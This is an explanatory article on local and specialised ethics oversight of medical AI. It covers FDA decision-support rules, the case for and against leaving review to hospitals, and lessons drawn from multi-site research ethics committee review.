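# Health AI ethics centres: local and specialised oversight of medical AI

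## What a health AI ethics centre is, and the argument from speed

A health AI ethics centre is a standing body, outside the national regulator, that reviews medical AI tools for safety, fairness and ethical acceptability. It may also monitor the tools once they are in use. A centre can serve one hospital, a region or a specialised institution. No law or proposal sets a standard name, and bodies that fit this description call themselves committees, assessment programmes or service centres.

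The usual argument for health AI ethics centres is speed. Generative models, which produce text, images or other content, can change every few months. Central regulators, the national agencies with legal power over medical products, work more slowly. These include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the United Kingdom. Supporters of local centres think that a body close to the patients would notice and deal with problems earlier. Whether they are right depends partly on how many of the tools the regulator reviews at all, and the FDA reviews rather few.

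### What a centre does

A centre can take on four tasks, in any combination. It can review a tool before a hospital adopts it, which may include local validation, meaning a test on the patients and in the working conditions of the place that will use the tool. It can advise, answering a clinician's or developer's question without giving a verdict. It can monitor tools in use, which regulators call post-market monitoring when the tool is a product on sale. Monitoring mostly means looking for drift, a change in a tool's performance over time because the patients, the practice or the model itself has changed. Finally, it may have the power to stop a tool, though another centre with the same title may only be able to write to a manager who has that power.

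A hospital may want a program that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Its IT committee will ask whether the program works with the records system, keeps data secure and fits the budget. A research ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), must approve research on people, so it would review any study the hospital ran on patients, but it would normally have no say over ordinary adoption. The central regulator would ask whether the program is a medical device and, if so, whether the manufacturer has shown it to be safe and effective for its stated purpose. A health AI ethics centre would address the remaining questions, such as whether the notes are as accurate for patients with strong accents as for everyone else, whether patients should know that a program is listening, who corrects the drafts, and whether the answers will still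 hold next year.

The centre does not have to do all the testing itself. It could rely on an assurance laboratory, an organisation that tests health AI tools against agreed standards on behalf of buyers or regulators.

### Which tools the FDA reviews

No federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI, the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen said in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* The reason is largely legal. The FDA reviews software as a medical device, and software counts as a device according to the purpose its maker intends for it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took part of the software that helps clinicians decide, known as clinical decision support, out of the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, gives its current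 reading of the law. Decision support escapes device status only if it passes four tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result, a radiologist's report or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
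4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA treats one blood glucose result as information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses the stream as a device. It also considers urgency. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, grows under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore still a device even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

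Under the guidance, software that offers a single recommendation would ordinarily fail the third test, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. The table shows how the rules apply to common kinds of tool.

| Tool | Position in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Note-drafting and administrative software | Outside FDA review | Its purpose is documentation or workflow |
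| List of treatment options for a doctor, with the guidelines behind it | Not a device | It passes all four tests |
| One suggested diagnosis for a doctor to check, where alternatives are highly improbable | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Sepsis or stroke alarm | Device | It drives an urgent decision |
| Software that reads X-rays | Device | It analyses a medical image |
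| Treatment advice written for patients | Device, though other FDA policies may soften the rules | The user is not a health professional |
| General consumer chatbot | Outside FDA review | Its maker does not sell it for a medical purpose |

The last two rows treat similar products differently. An app is a device if its maker sells it as a source of treatment advice, but a general chatbot that answers the same patient's question is not. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's remit, although researchers and patient groups want that to change. It also described a generative AI feature that the diabetes company Dexcom added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not require a submission to the FDA.

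Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice, used a generative tool that reads a radiologist's findings and drafts the "impression", the summary at the end of the report. The tool was not a regulated device, so the practice ran its own evaluation, in which a panel of radiologists examined 3,000 reports. MedTech Dive reported from an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024 that the drafts had a clinically significant error rate of 4.8%, against 1% once a radiologist had edited them. In one case the findings mentioned a femur without giving the side, and the draft named the wrong leg. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules on a very similar function, a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation for a clinician to finalise, so someone else has to find such errors.

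### How many devices, and how many generative ones

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the number of AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at 1,614, up from 1,451 a year earlier. A government spokesperson confirmed to MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, none of them used generative AI or a large language model. In late 2024 the list had nearly 1,000 devices, and none of those used generative AI either.

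The authorised tools come mostly from specialties that work with images, as AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports. When the FDA's list held 1,247 devices, 1,195 of them (96%) had come through the 510(k) route, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Under 510(k), a manufacturer generally has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which is a lower standard than proving that it improves patient outcomes. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) describes a study that found evaluations of patient outcomes for only three of more than 1,300 devices. A hospital that buys a cleared device will therefore usually still need to find out whether it helps patients.

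The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most companies were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", building administrative tools and the like until the agency makes its requirements clear. The lack of FDA-authorised generative products therefore doesn't reflect a backlog of applications. The generative AI now in hospitals is there largely because it needed no authorisation.

### The argument from speed

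Supporters of local oversight rarely set the argument out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Medical AI models, generative ones above all, change often.
2. A tool's performance depends on the site that uses it.
3. Central review is slow compared with the rate of change.
4. Local bodies can find and correct problems sooner.
5. Therefore local bodies should do at least a large part of the reviewing and monitoring.

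A 2022 proposal to leave most clinical AI to local health systems is an early relative of this argument.

The claim that sites differ is well supported, and it would favour local validation even if models never changed. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that the same system may give very different results in different hospitals, depending on resources, staffing, training and users' experience. At the 2024 FDA meeting, Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said that no two of his organisation's 2,000 scanners were the same. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* (2023), a viewpoint article by British and American researchers, describes some ways that differences can arise. A new CT scanner may produce 1 mm slices where the old one produced 5 mm slices, or an oxygen probe may start to send the number "97" where the software expects the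 text "97%". A national review completed before the hospital bought the equipment would not detect either change. This evidence consists of testimony and examples of mechanisms, though, and does not show how large the differences between sites are for generative tools.

The premise that medical AI changes frequently is harder to apply to authorised devices, because the rules restrict changes. The same 2023 article calls approved algorithms "practically locked" because their behaviour stays fixed after approval. It criticises this, noting that a model trained in 2018 to recognise pneumonia on a chest X-ray could not tell it from COVID-19. The rules have since loosened, and manufacturers can now agree some updates with the FDA in advance, but the agency still controls changes. On 17 September 2026 it refused a request from the Australian company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software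 from premarket review in exchange for monitoring after sale. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary, concludes that software companies cannot push a clinically meaningful change out to hospitals as a routine update.

So the tools that change rapidly are mostly ones the FDA does not review. Without a three-week local review, a note-drafting program would get no outside review. The argument is therefore about coverage rather than speed, which makes it stronger, because a centre could be useful without being faster than the FDA.

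Much of the evidence on whether central review is slow concerns the writing of rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026, changes no policy and is not even draft guidance. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. On that precedent, formal policy on generative devices could take months or years. However, AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

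However, slow rulemaking does not have to delay decisions about products. Covington also notes that the FDA accepted its first plans for pre-agreed updates as early as 2020, well before it had guidance on them. The agency can also write rules quickly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it issued its decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size. It published a corrected version 23 days later. Some of the delay in central regulation comes from consultation. Agencies and local centres can both move faster by skipping it, but doing so has drawbacks.

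### An update every three months, a review of six

To illustrate the complaint with hypothetical figures, suppose a developer releases a new version of a model every three months and a review takes six months.

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a medical AI system every three months, and the regulator takes six months to review a version. The developer releases and submits version 1 on 1 January, and the regulator approves it on 1 July, the day version 3 comes out. If the developer submits every version on release, the regulator approves one every quarter, but each is two releases behind by then. If the regulator can review only one version at a time, it starts on version 3 in July, approves it in January when version 5 comes out, and never reviews versions 2 and 4.

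If a hospital runs only approved versions, its software is always between six and nine months old, even when the regulator reviews every release. If version 2 fixed a dangerous fault in April, patients wait until October for the fix. If the hospital instead installs each version on release, its approval is for a version it no longer runs.

A local centre that needs three weeks would approve version 2 before the end of April, and the approval would stay current for about ten weeks. That is an improvement, but the centre must repeat the work four times a year for every such tool. Cohen said that people in major hospital systems put the cost of properly vetting one complex new algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000. Vetting every release at that price would cost $1.2 million to $2 million a year per tool. Later reviews of the same tool should cost much less than the first, but a new version of a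 generative model can behave differently in ways its maker did not plan, and a centre that checks only the announced changes may miss them.

The example also assumes that every release needs a complete review. Pre-agreed updates and staged authorisation let a central regulator move faster by not requiring one each time.

### The four parts of response time

Review time is only one of the delays that matter to patients. A better measure is response time, which runs from a change or fault in an AI tool to corrective action everywhere the tool is used. It includes the time taken to detect the problem, decide what to do, act, and spread the decision to other users. A local body does not shorten all of these steps.

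Local oversight helps most with detection, at least for faults specific to the site. Staff who installed a new scanner, for example, are well placed to notice that the software has begun to misread its images. Rare faults are harder to detect locally. If an error occurs once in 5,000 uses, a hospital that uses the tool 500 times a month will see one case every ten months on average, and may well take it for bad luck. A hundred such hospitals that pool their reports will see ten cases a month. A local body may also be the last to hear of a change in the underlying model. Many generative products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company owns and updates. If the device maker needs a contract to learn of these updates, the hospital does too. According to Covington, the FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect them.

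A small body that knows its own wards can decide quickly, but it can also be slow if its committee meets once a month or lacks anyone who can judge the evidence. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, told the 2024 meeting that he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The Radiology Partners test suggests that this was too sweeping, since a private practice had measured a tool's error rate on its own reports. But a large practice with its own AI staff is not typical, and medical organisations themselves are wary of validating AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that in October 2026 provider groups were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped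 to evaluate them.

A hospital can switch off a tool the same afternoon it finds a problem, and a national agency is unlikely to act that fast. A centre shares this advantage if it has the power to stop tools. If it can only advise, a manager must first read the advice and agree with it. Switching the tool off is also the only remedy fully under local control. Only the developer can repair the model, and it has more reason to hurry for a regulator that can bar the product from the national market than for one customer among hundreds.

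The weak point of local oversight is spreading a decision to other hospitals. A centre may stop a faulty tool within a day, but if other hospitals use the tool, the full response takes longer, because each must hear of the fault and make its own decision, which may differ. A regulator's order covers the whole country at once. Cohen complained to the Harvard Gazette that evaluating the same tools repeatedly in many places, without sharing the results, "seems like a real waste", and in this case it wastes time.

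One remedy is mutual recognition, under which one centre's approval is valid in the territory of all the others. The second hospital would not need a second review. However, a careless centre's approval would also apply at every hospital in the scheme, and withdrawals would be no faster unless the centres agreed to recognise those as well.

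## The proposal to leave most clinical AI regulation to local health systems

*A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (Panch, Duralde and colleagues, 2022) proposes that local health systems regulate most clinical AI and the central regulator only a few kinds of tool. In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022), W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, takes much the same view but is more doubtful that hospitals can do the work. Both papers predate ChatGPT, and most of the tools they discuss predict something, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. Not all of their arguments apply to a generative model that one company updates for every customer at once.

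### Why central regulation might not scale

An AI model is much easier to develop than a drug or a physical device, so Panch and colleagues expected regulators to run short of capacity. They projected 185 submissions in 2025 and 274 in 2030 by extending in a straight line the yearly numbers of AI devices in the FDA's public list from 2014 to 2020. At constant efficiency, the FDA would need about twice its resources by 2025 and almost three times by 2030. They thought the true numbers would be higher.

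The proposal was right about the number of devices. The FDA had authorised 903 AI devices by August 2024 and more than 1,350 by January 2026, according to figures in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026). That is over 300 a year, more than the projection for 2030, although the pace may have slowed since, as the latest count is only 163 higher than a year earlier. The FDA still managed to authorise all these devices, but it may have done so by requiring little information about them. A study that Price cites found that fewer than one in three of the 903 devices came with performance figures for each sex, and fewer than one in four with figures by age. The count also leaves out every tool that never reaches the FDA. If the agency had to review those too, the argument that there are too many devices for it to handle would be much stronger.

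Panch and colleagues give three further reasons. First, models should change as their data change, and under the ordinary rules each change requires a new application. Second, many models are black boxes that do not separate cause from correlation, so regulators cannot always predict where they will fail. Third, a regulator that examines a tool in isolation cannot account for the staff, routines and patients that determine its results in a particular hospital.

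The black-box argument gives little support to local review, because a hospital cannot see how the model works either. It can only monitor the results, which requires enough cases. Only the argument about local conditions would still hold if the FDA had unlimited staff.

### What stays with the central regulator

Under the proposal, central regulation would cover tools that work without any clinician review, tools with a high potential to harm patients, and tools meant for national use, such as those in a national screening programme. The wording is unclear about whether a tool must meet both of the first two conditions or just one. For example, a sepsis alarm can do serious harm, but a clinician decides how to respond to it. The central regulator would oversee the alarm if one condition is enough, but each hospital would regulate its own if both are required.

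Clinician review is also a weak basis for exempting AI from FDA review. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Price cites a growing body of research showing that physicians are poorly prepared to check AI recommendations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the paper concludes that policymakers should rely less on clinicians to oversee AI. Developers can also exploit the exemption. Price's 2022 essay mentions that some had talked to FDA officials about how to keep enough human involvement to avoid review.

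A pilot in Utah shows that the line between local and central regulation can be awkward to draw. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) describes Doctronic, an AI system that helps to renew existing prescriptions. In the current phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every request. If clinician review determines who regulates a system, Doctronic would be a local responsibility now and a central one once practitioners stopped authorising requests, although the model would be the same. In April, although a practitioner was authorising every request, the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the programme pending further discussion, arguing that a renewal requires clinical reassessment.

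### What local health systems would have to build

Each health system would have a department of clinical AI, which would test tools before use, deploy them, monitor them and recalibrate them when their performance declined. A separate body, similar to a health AI ethics centre, would oversee the department's changes to models, much as an IRB oversees research. Its approvals would be limited in scope and time.

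Panch and colleagues say plainly that this was not yet possible in 2022. They name five prerequisites, which they settled on through informal discussion among themselves:

1. A new medical specialty of clinical AI, whose members would be ultimately accountable for the tools in use.
2. A framework for accountability. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation and departs from the standard of care may be liable if the patient comes to harm, but there was almost no case law on the matter.
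3. Open data, so that independent researchers can reproduce a developer's results, and a local benchmark dataset for each place that adopts a tool.
4. Registries that record which patients have had what the article calls a "dose of AI".
5. Public engagement, including research into whether patients and clinicians would accept local approval as equivalent to national certification.

A hospital could not supply most of these by itself, so the scheme would begin with a large amount of central work. Courts or legislatures must settle liability. Registries would need new billing codes that hospitals everywhere adopt, and institutions would have to coordinate to share data. Panch and colleagues compare their scheme to financial auditing, where many auditors apply one set of international standards, but medicine would first have to write its standards. They end by asking the existing regulators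 to produce an operational plan.

The proposal also would not reduce the total amount of regulation. The authors accept that it would move the burden to clinicians and hospitals, who they think would handle it better "with adequate resources and collaboration". They offer no evidence from a health system that had tried it, and Price worries about the condition that resources be adequate.

### Price on the hospitals that cannot do it

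Panch and colleagues fear that the FDA will have too much to review, whereas Price's essay begins with the many tools that the agency never reviews. Hospitals build tools for their own use, and the FDA may have no authority over a tool that never enters interstate commerce. Electronic health record vendors build prediction tools into their software, and as of 2022 none of those tools appeared to have gone through FDA review before release.

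Price thinks national review suits some of the tools it covers much better than others. Software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from one standard camera should work about as well in an Alabama clinic as in a Boston teaching hospital. A program that forecasts how many patients will arrive tomorrow may be useless outside the hospital that built it. The difference is not always obvious. Detecting skin cancer from photographs is a less general task than it seems, because skin colour affects the results and image collections from different places show very different patients.

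Price then describes how three academic medical centres handled the work in 2021. Duke moved each model through a series of stages, from tests on old data to a silent trial and a prospective study, before considering it for routine care. New York University's Langone centre gave the job to an in-house team. At Michigan, a committee of clinicians and technical staff ran each model in the background for at least six months before deciding whether to use it. The hypothetical national review also took six months, so a careful local body will not necessarily be quicker than a regulator. Both have to spend some of that time waiting for patients to arrive and outcomes to become clear.

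These three are rich institutions. Price calls it "a recipe for failure" to expect every site that uses medical AI to create its own governance. Michigan's committee members do the work on top of other jobs, and a hospital that is short of staff has nobody to spare. The small and rural hospitals that might gain most from AI, because they have few specialists, are among the least able to check it. (The cost of local review became a practical matter when American accreditors issued guidance that makes each hospital its own overseer.)

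Price suggests two partial remedies. Small hospitals could hand over some of the checking. The FDA could establish that a tool works in principle, and an organisation such as OCHIN, which supplies technology to its member health organisations, could vet products for them. Policymakers could also pay for shared monitoring software, representative datasets and step-by-step procedures. The procedures would have to specify which checks a hospital can skip if it cannot afford them all, and which it must be able to perform if it is to use the tool. Price admits that this is a hard question and does not answer it. The question matters more than the choice between central and local regulation, since a local system without an answer would leave poorer hospitals to use unchecked tools or none.

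### What carries over from international institutions

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, climate and arms agreements to examine whether one strong authority or many small ones should govern AI globally. Of the six considerations they identified, two favour a central body, two count against it, and two depend on how well it is designed. Only some of this applies to hospitals, because they must obey the law, whereas states can refuse to join a treaty.

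| Consideration | International example | Does it apply to hospitals? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fear of clashing with World Trade Organization rules made negotiators keep trade measures out of environmental treaties | Yes. A regulator can bar a product from the market, while a hospital can only decline to use it |
| Efficiency and participation | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain the states that must attend and report | Yes. Hospitals repeat one another's work, and small ones cannot keep up |
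| Slowness and brittleness | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 | Partly. The regulator already exists, but it can be slow to adapt |
| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Hardly. Device law binds everyone without asking for consent |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them | Yes, though the shoppers are vendors |
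| Coordination | Separate trade agreements merged into one system over decades | Yes. Hospitals may converge on common practice, but slowly |

Much of Cihon and colleagues' argument about slowness, the one supporters of local centres would most like to use, does not apply here. It mainly concerns how long sovereign states take to set up an institution, and the United States set up the FDA long ago. Their point about brittleness fits better, because the FDA acknowledges that its system of device regulation was not designed for adaptive AI, and an old mandate of that kind is hard to change.

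Cihon and colleagues also observe that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. That is reassuring if the parts are independent, but if fifty hospitals each approve a tool after reading the same vendor's test report, an error in that report could mislead all of them.

Vendors in the United States already have scope for forum shopping. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on health AI in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. A vendor could launch in the states or hospitals with the least scrutiny, then cite those customers when selling to others. Mutual recognition would make this easier. But forum shopping can also raise standards. Cihon and colleagues cite campaigners who left a stalled UN forum and obtained a ban on landmines elsewhere. A demanding hospital could likewise set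 a higher standard than the regulator's, and others could copy it.

### Site-specific faults and common faults

The 2022 case for local regulation is strong for site-specific faults, which arise from how a tool interacts with one hospital's patients, equipment or routines. It is weak for common faults, which lie in the tool itself and appear wherever hospitals use it. How well the case applies to generative AI therefore depends on where the faults come from.

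Price's 2026 article draws a similar distinction, between an unchanged model in a changing setting and a model that itself changes. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because an unchanged model can start to fail in many places at once. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, for example, sepsis predictors performed much worse across many hospitals because the patients were suddenly different.

Some of the best-known failures of predictive tools also came from faults shared by every site that used them. Panch and colleagues open with an algorithm that scored patients' health needs by what their care had cost. Black patients tended to receive less care than equally sick white patients, so their care cost less and the algorithm scored them as healthier. A hospital could have discovered this in its own records, but the fault came from the developer's decision to use cost as the measure of need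 for every customer.

It can be hard to tell whether a model's fault is local or common to every site. Epic, the largest American vendor of health records software, distributed a sepsis predictor to hospitals around the country, and outside researchers found that it performed very poorly. Price's 2022 essay offers two possible explanations, and results from a single hospital could not distinguish them. The model may have used a doctor's order for antibiotics as a warning sign, when the order showed that the doctor already suspected infection. That fault would be present at every site. Or hospitals may have defined and coded sepsis differently, which would affect each site in its own way.

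Suppose twenty hospitals use the same note-drafting program, and an update makes it invent a drug allergy in one note in 1,000 at every hospital. Each hospital checks 300 notes after the update, so each has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of finding at least one invented allergy. On average, about fifteen of the twenty find none and approve the update, and most of the others find only one. If the hospitals pool their 6,000 notes, they should find about six, enough to suggest a pattern.

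Suppose instead that the update works well at nineteen hospitals, but at the twentieth it misreads a local abbreviation and records a nonexistent allergy in one note in 50. That hospital should find about six errors in its 300 notes, and will probably stop using the program. The pooled total is again about six in 6,000, so anyone who looks only at the national average will see the same mild problem as before and miss the hospital where the program is dangerous. The hospitals therefore need both pooled results and separate results for each site.

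Since 2022, the balance has shifted towards faults that many hospitals share. When a vendor updates a note-drafting program, or another company updates the foundation model behind it, every customer can receive the same new fault in the same week. Panch and colleagues had screening programmes in mind when they reserved tools "applied at national scale by design" for the central regulator, but a generative product that one company sells to hundreds of hospitals arguably fits that description too. On this reading, their exception would cover much of the commercial generative AI now in use, and their default of local regulation would apply mainly to tools that hospitals build or adapt themselves.

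Local bodies would still have work to do. Price notes that a language model's answers depend on the instructions and documents its users supply. A hospital that connects a model to its own treatment guidelines can create a fault that exists nowhere else, for instance by leaving an outdated guideline in the collection. Local problems can also be more harmful. Price cites a study of AI device problems reported to the FDA. Most were technical, but problems with how people used a device, or how it fitted into their work, were four times as likely to harm a patient. A central tester, working without the hospital's staff and routines, may miss most of these problems.

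### Who would pool the results

Hospitals could pool their reviews without a regulator by sharing their findings directly, or by paying somebody else to test on their behalf, as Shah, Halamka and Saria (2024) propose in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. The United States already pools reports nationally in the FDA's database of device problems, but this works badly for AI. According to the studies in Price's 2026 article, 98% of the AI-related reports from 2010 to 2023 concerned just five devices, and most described the problem only as "malfunction". Almost a third of reports on devices of all kinds arrive late, usually by more than half a year. The database was also never meant to cover tools that are not devices.

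HealthAI, a non-profit that works with national regulators, wants an early-warning system that would alert every agency in its network when a harmful effect is detected in one country, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ensuring Ethical AI Implementation*. Each agency would still decide how to respond.

No published proposal for such a network appears to use the name "health AI ethics centres". The closest design for generative models is a plan by Bressman and colleagues to license them somewhat as states license doctors. The University of Pennsylvania's Leonard Davis Institute describes the plan in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme. The FDA could keep assessing products before sale, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 state authorities. Selected health systems with expertise in AI would serve as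 "implementation centers".

Panch and colleagues also compare clinical AI to doctors, but see no reason for a national agency to approve most algorithms. They regard clinical AI as medical knowledge in coded form, and no national agency approves what each doctor knows. The comparison works for a model that one hospital has trained on its own patients. A vendor's language model is more like a single doctor on duty in every hospital, whose mistaken belief about a drug would affect patients across the country. A national licence makes more sense for such a doctor. Local supervision does too, because even a good doctor has to learn how a new ward works.

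AI tools that hospitals build themselves need a different arrangement, since no vendor or other customer is watching them. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics, and Human Care* describes a proposal to borrow from CLIA, the American law on clinical laboratories. Under CLIA, the government certifies and inspects laboratories but does not normally approve each test that a laboratory develops for itself. Similarly, a hospital could approve its own AI models while an outside inspector checked whether it was competent to do so. The poorer hospitals that Price worries about would also learn clearly whether they should be building models at all.

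## Research ethics committees as a precedent for local review

Medicine already has a large system of local review in its research ethics committees, which for half a century have decided whether studies on people may go ahead. Researchers have often recorded what happens when many committees judge the same study. The results were poor enough that the United States now requires a single committee to review most federally funded studies at several institutions.

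### How research came under local committees

The American system followed a scandal. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow hundreds of African American men at Tuskegee, Alabama, some with syphilis and some without, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, the act required organisations that applied for federal health funding for research on people to set up a board to review that research. About 1,800 organisations now run some 2,300 boards, most of them at universities.

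Under the federal rules, a board can approve a proposed study, demand changes or reject it. It reviews the riskier studies at least once a year while they run, and it can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Hospital managers may block a study the board has approved but may not allow one it has rejected. A health AI ethics centre that can only advise lacks these powers.

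Each board must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, but these members do not always have much influence. According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, non-scientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, said their colleagues listened to them. At academic health centres, however, lay and outside members reported feeling ill prepared and not respected. An AI centre that gives one patient a seat among data scientists could easily have the same problem.

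### One protocol, many committees

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals across the United States, so its researchers can plan one study for dozens of its sites. In the 2000s, they still had to apply to separate review boards. In *Variation in Institutional Review processes for a multisite observational study*, Vick, Finan and colleagues (2005) tracked the approvals for a study of hernia patients. They found that the process took a lot of time and money, and concluded that a national Veterans Affairs board would greatly reduce the burden.

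Another Veterans Affairs trial, MI-Plus, needed approval at 48 facilities. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* reports that the median approval took 255 days in the first phase of recruitment and 94 in the second, mainly because the coordinating centre had hired someone who knew how the boards worked. Most facilities first sent the study to a research and development committee, which took up most of the time. The ethics board then needed only two to four weeks. A hospital that adds an AI ethics centre to its IT, security and purchasing committees could cause similar delays.

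Local review can be costly even when the boards agree about the risk. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes a team led by Laura Petersen that wanted to run a study at 17 sites. The team obtained 14 approvals over 27 months and spent nearly $170,000 in staff time, or about $12,000 per approval. All 14 boards decided that the study posed minimal risk.

Approval times for the same protocol vary widely. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports a survey of 68 hospitals that had received the same study, where approval took between 1 and 303 days from submission. Most boards used an expedited procedure, in which one or a few members decide, while 17% sent the study to the full board and others exempted it. The expedited reviews took longer than the full ones. Polito, Cribbs and colleagues surveyed 36 investigators in an intensive-care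 study for *Navigating the institutional review board approval process*. Approval took a median of 30 days and ranged from 5 days to five and a half months.

The boards also disagree about substance. McWilliams found that 31 boards rated the risk of one genetic study anywhere from minimal to high. Some variation between places is reasonable, since laws and local expectations differ. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, a study of brain-injury research, attributes the differences it found mainly to inconsistent national rules, and accepts that policymakers must respect local cultural preferences. But a protocol cannot carry both minimal and high risk for similar participants, so some of McWilliams's boards must have misjudged it.

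Local boards can be quick. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a quality improvement study through 14 boards, which took 14 days on average. The researchers at each site had already taken an average of 45 days to submit the application, perhaps because they were unsure how to interpret the rules. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, analysed 807 trials at five University of California campuses and found that busier boards were slower. Three committees had a median approval time of 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the others.

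If a model changes every three months, a 57-day review would take up almost two-thirds of each version's life. Once a tool is in use, a delayed repair also leaves a known fault in place, which is a different harm from postponing the benefits of a study. If 68 hospitals each had to approve a repair and took as long as the boards in the survey, the first would have the safer version within a day and the last would wait ten months.

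The research rules sensibly let researchers change an approved study without waiting for the board if they must do so to remove an immediate hazard to participants. An AI centre could likewise let hospitals install an urgent repair before the centre reviews it. This would be riskier with a generative model than with a written protocol, because the repair might introduce new faults.

### From many reviews to one

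Hospitals first tried to solve the problem through reliance agreements, under which one institution accepts another's ethics review. Regional AI committees in the English NHS would do much the same under a proposal for mutual recognition. *The SMART IRB platform* describes how American institutions used these agreements to build state and regional networks. The agreements worked locally, but their terms differed and each institution's lawyers had to approve them, so researchers who worked across several networks faced additional paperwork. A single national agreement eventually replaced much of this negotiation.

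The federal government began to revise its rules in July 2011. According to *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, separate reviews duplicated and often contradicted one another, consumed large parts of research grants and could prevent studies from starting. Some findings suggested that repeated review made studies less likely to meet ethical standards. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* offers a possible explanation: when many boards review the same study, responsibility is spread among them, and each can assume that another has looked closely.

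NIH announced in 2016 that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded, and the policy took effect on 25 January 2018. On 20 January 2020 a change to the Common Rule, the shared federal regulation on human research, extended the requirement to most federally supported research at more than one institution. Company-funded trials are outside both rules, although many use a central board anyway.

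It is unclear how much time this has saved. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, concluded that many of the expected benefits had yet to appear. Many investigators and research offices felt that the policy had shifted or increased the burden. Anecdotal reports described faster starts, but institutions still lacked the systems to test whether these were typical. The Trial Innovation Network, whose central boards review multi-site trials, had similar difficulties. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* reports that research teams were unprepared and that planners had paid too little attention to the true cost. Teams did get better at the process with experience.

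Even when a single board makes the ethics decision for a study, each hospital still has to check its own staff, contracts and state law, and it may insist on repeating the ethics review. Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, found that even with one board of record, approval took 103 days longer for sites affiliated with top research universities.

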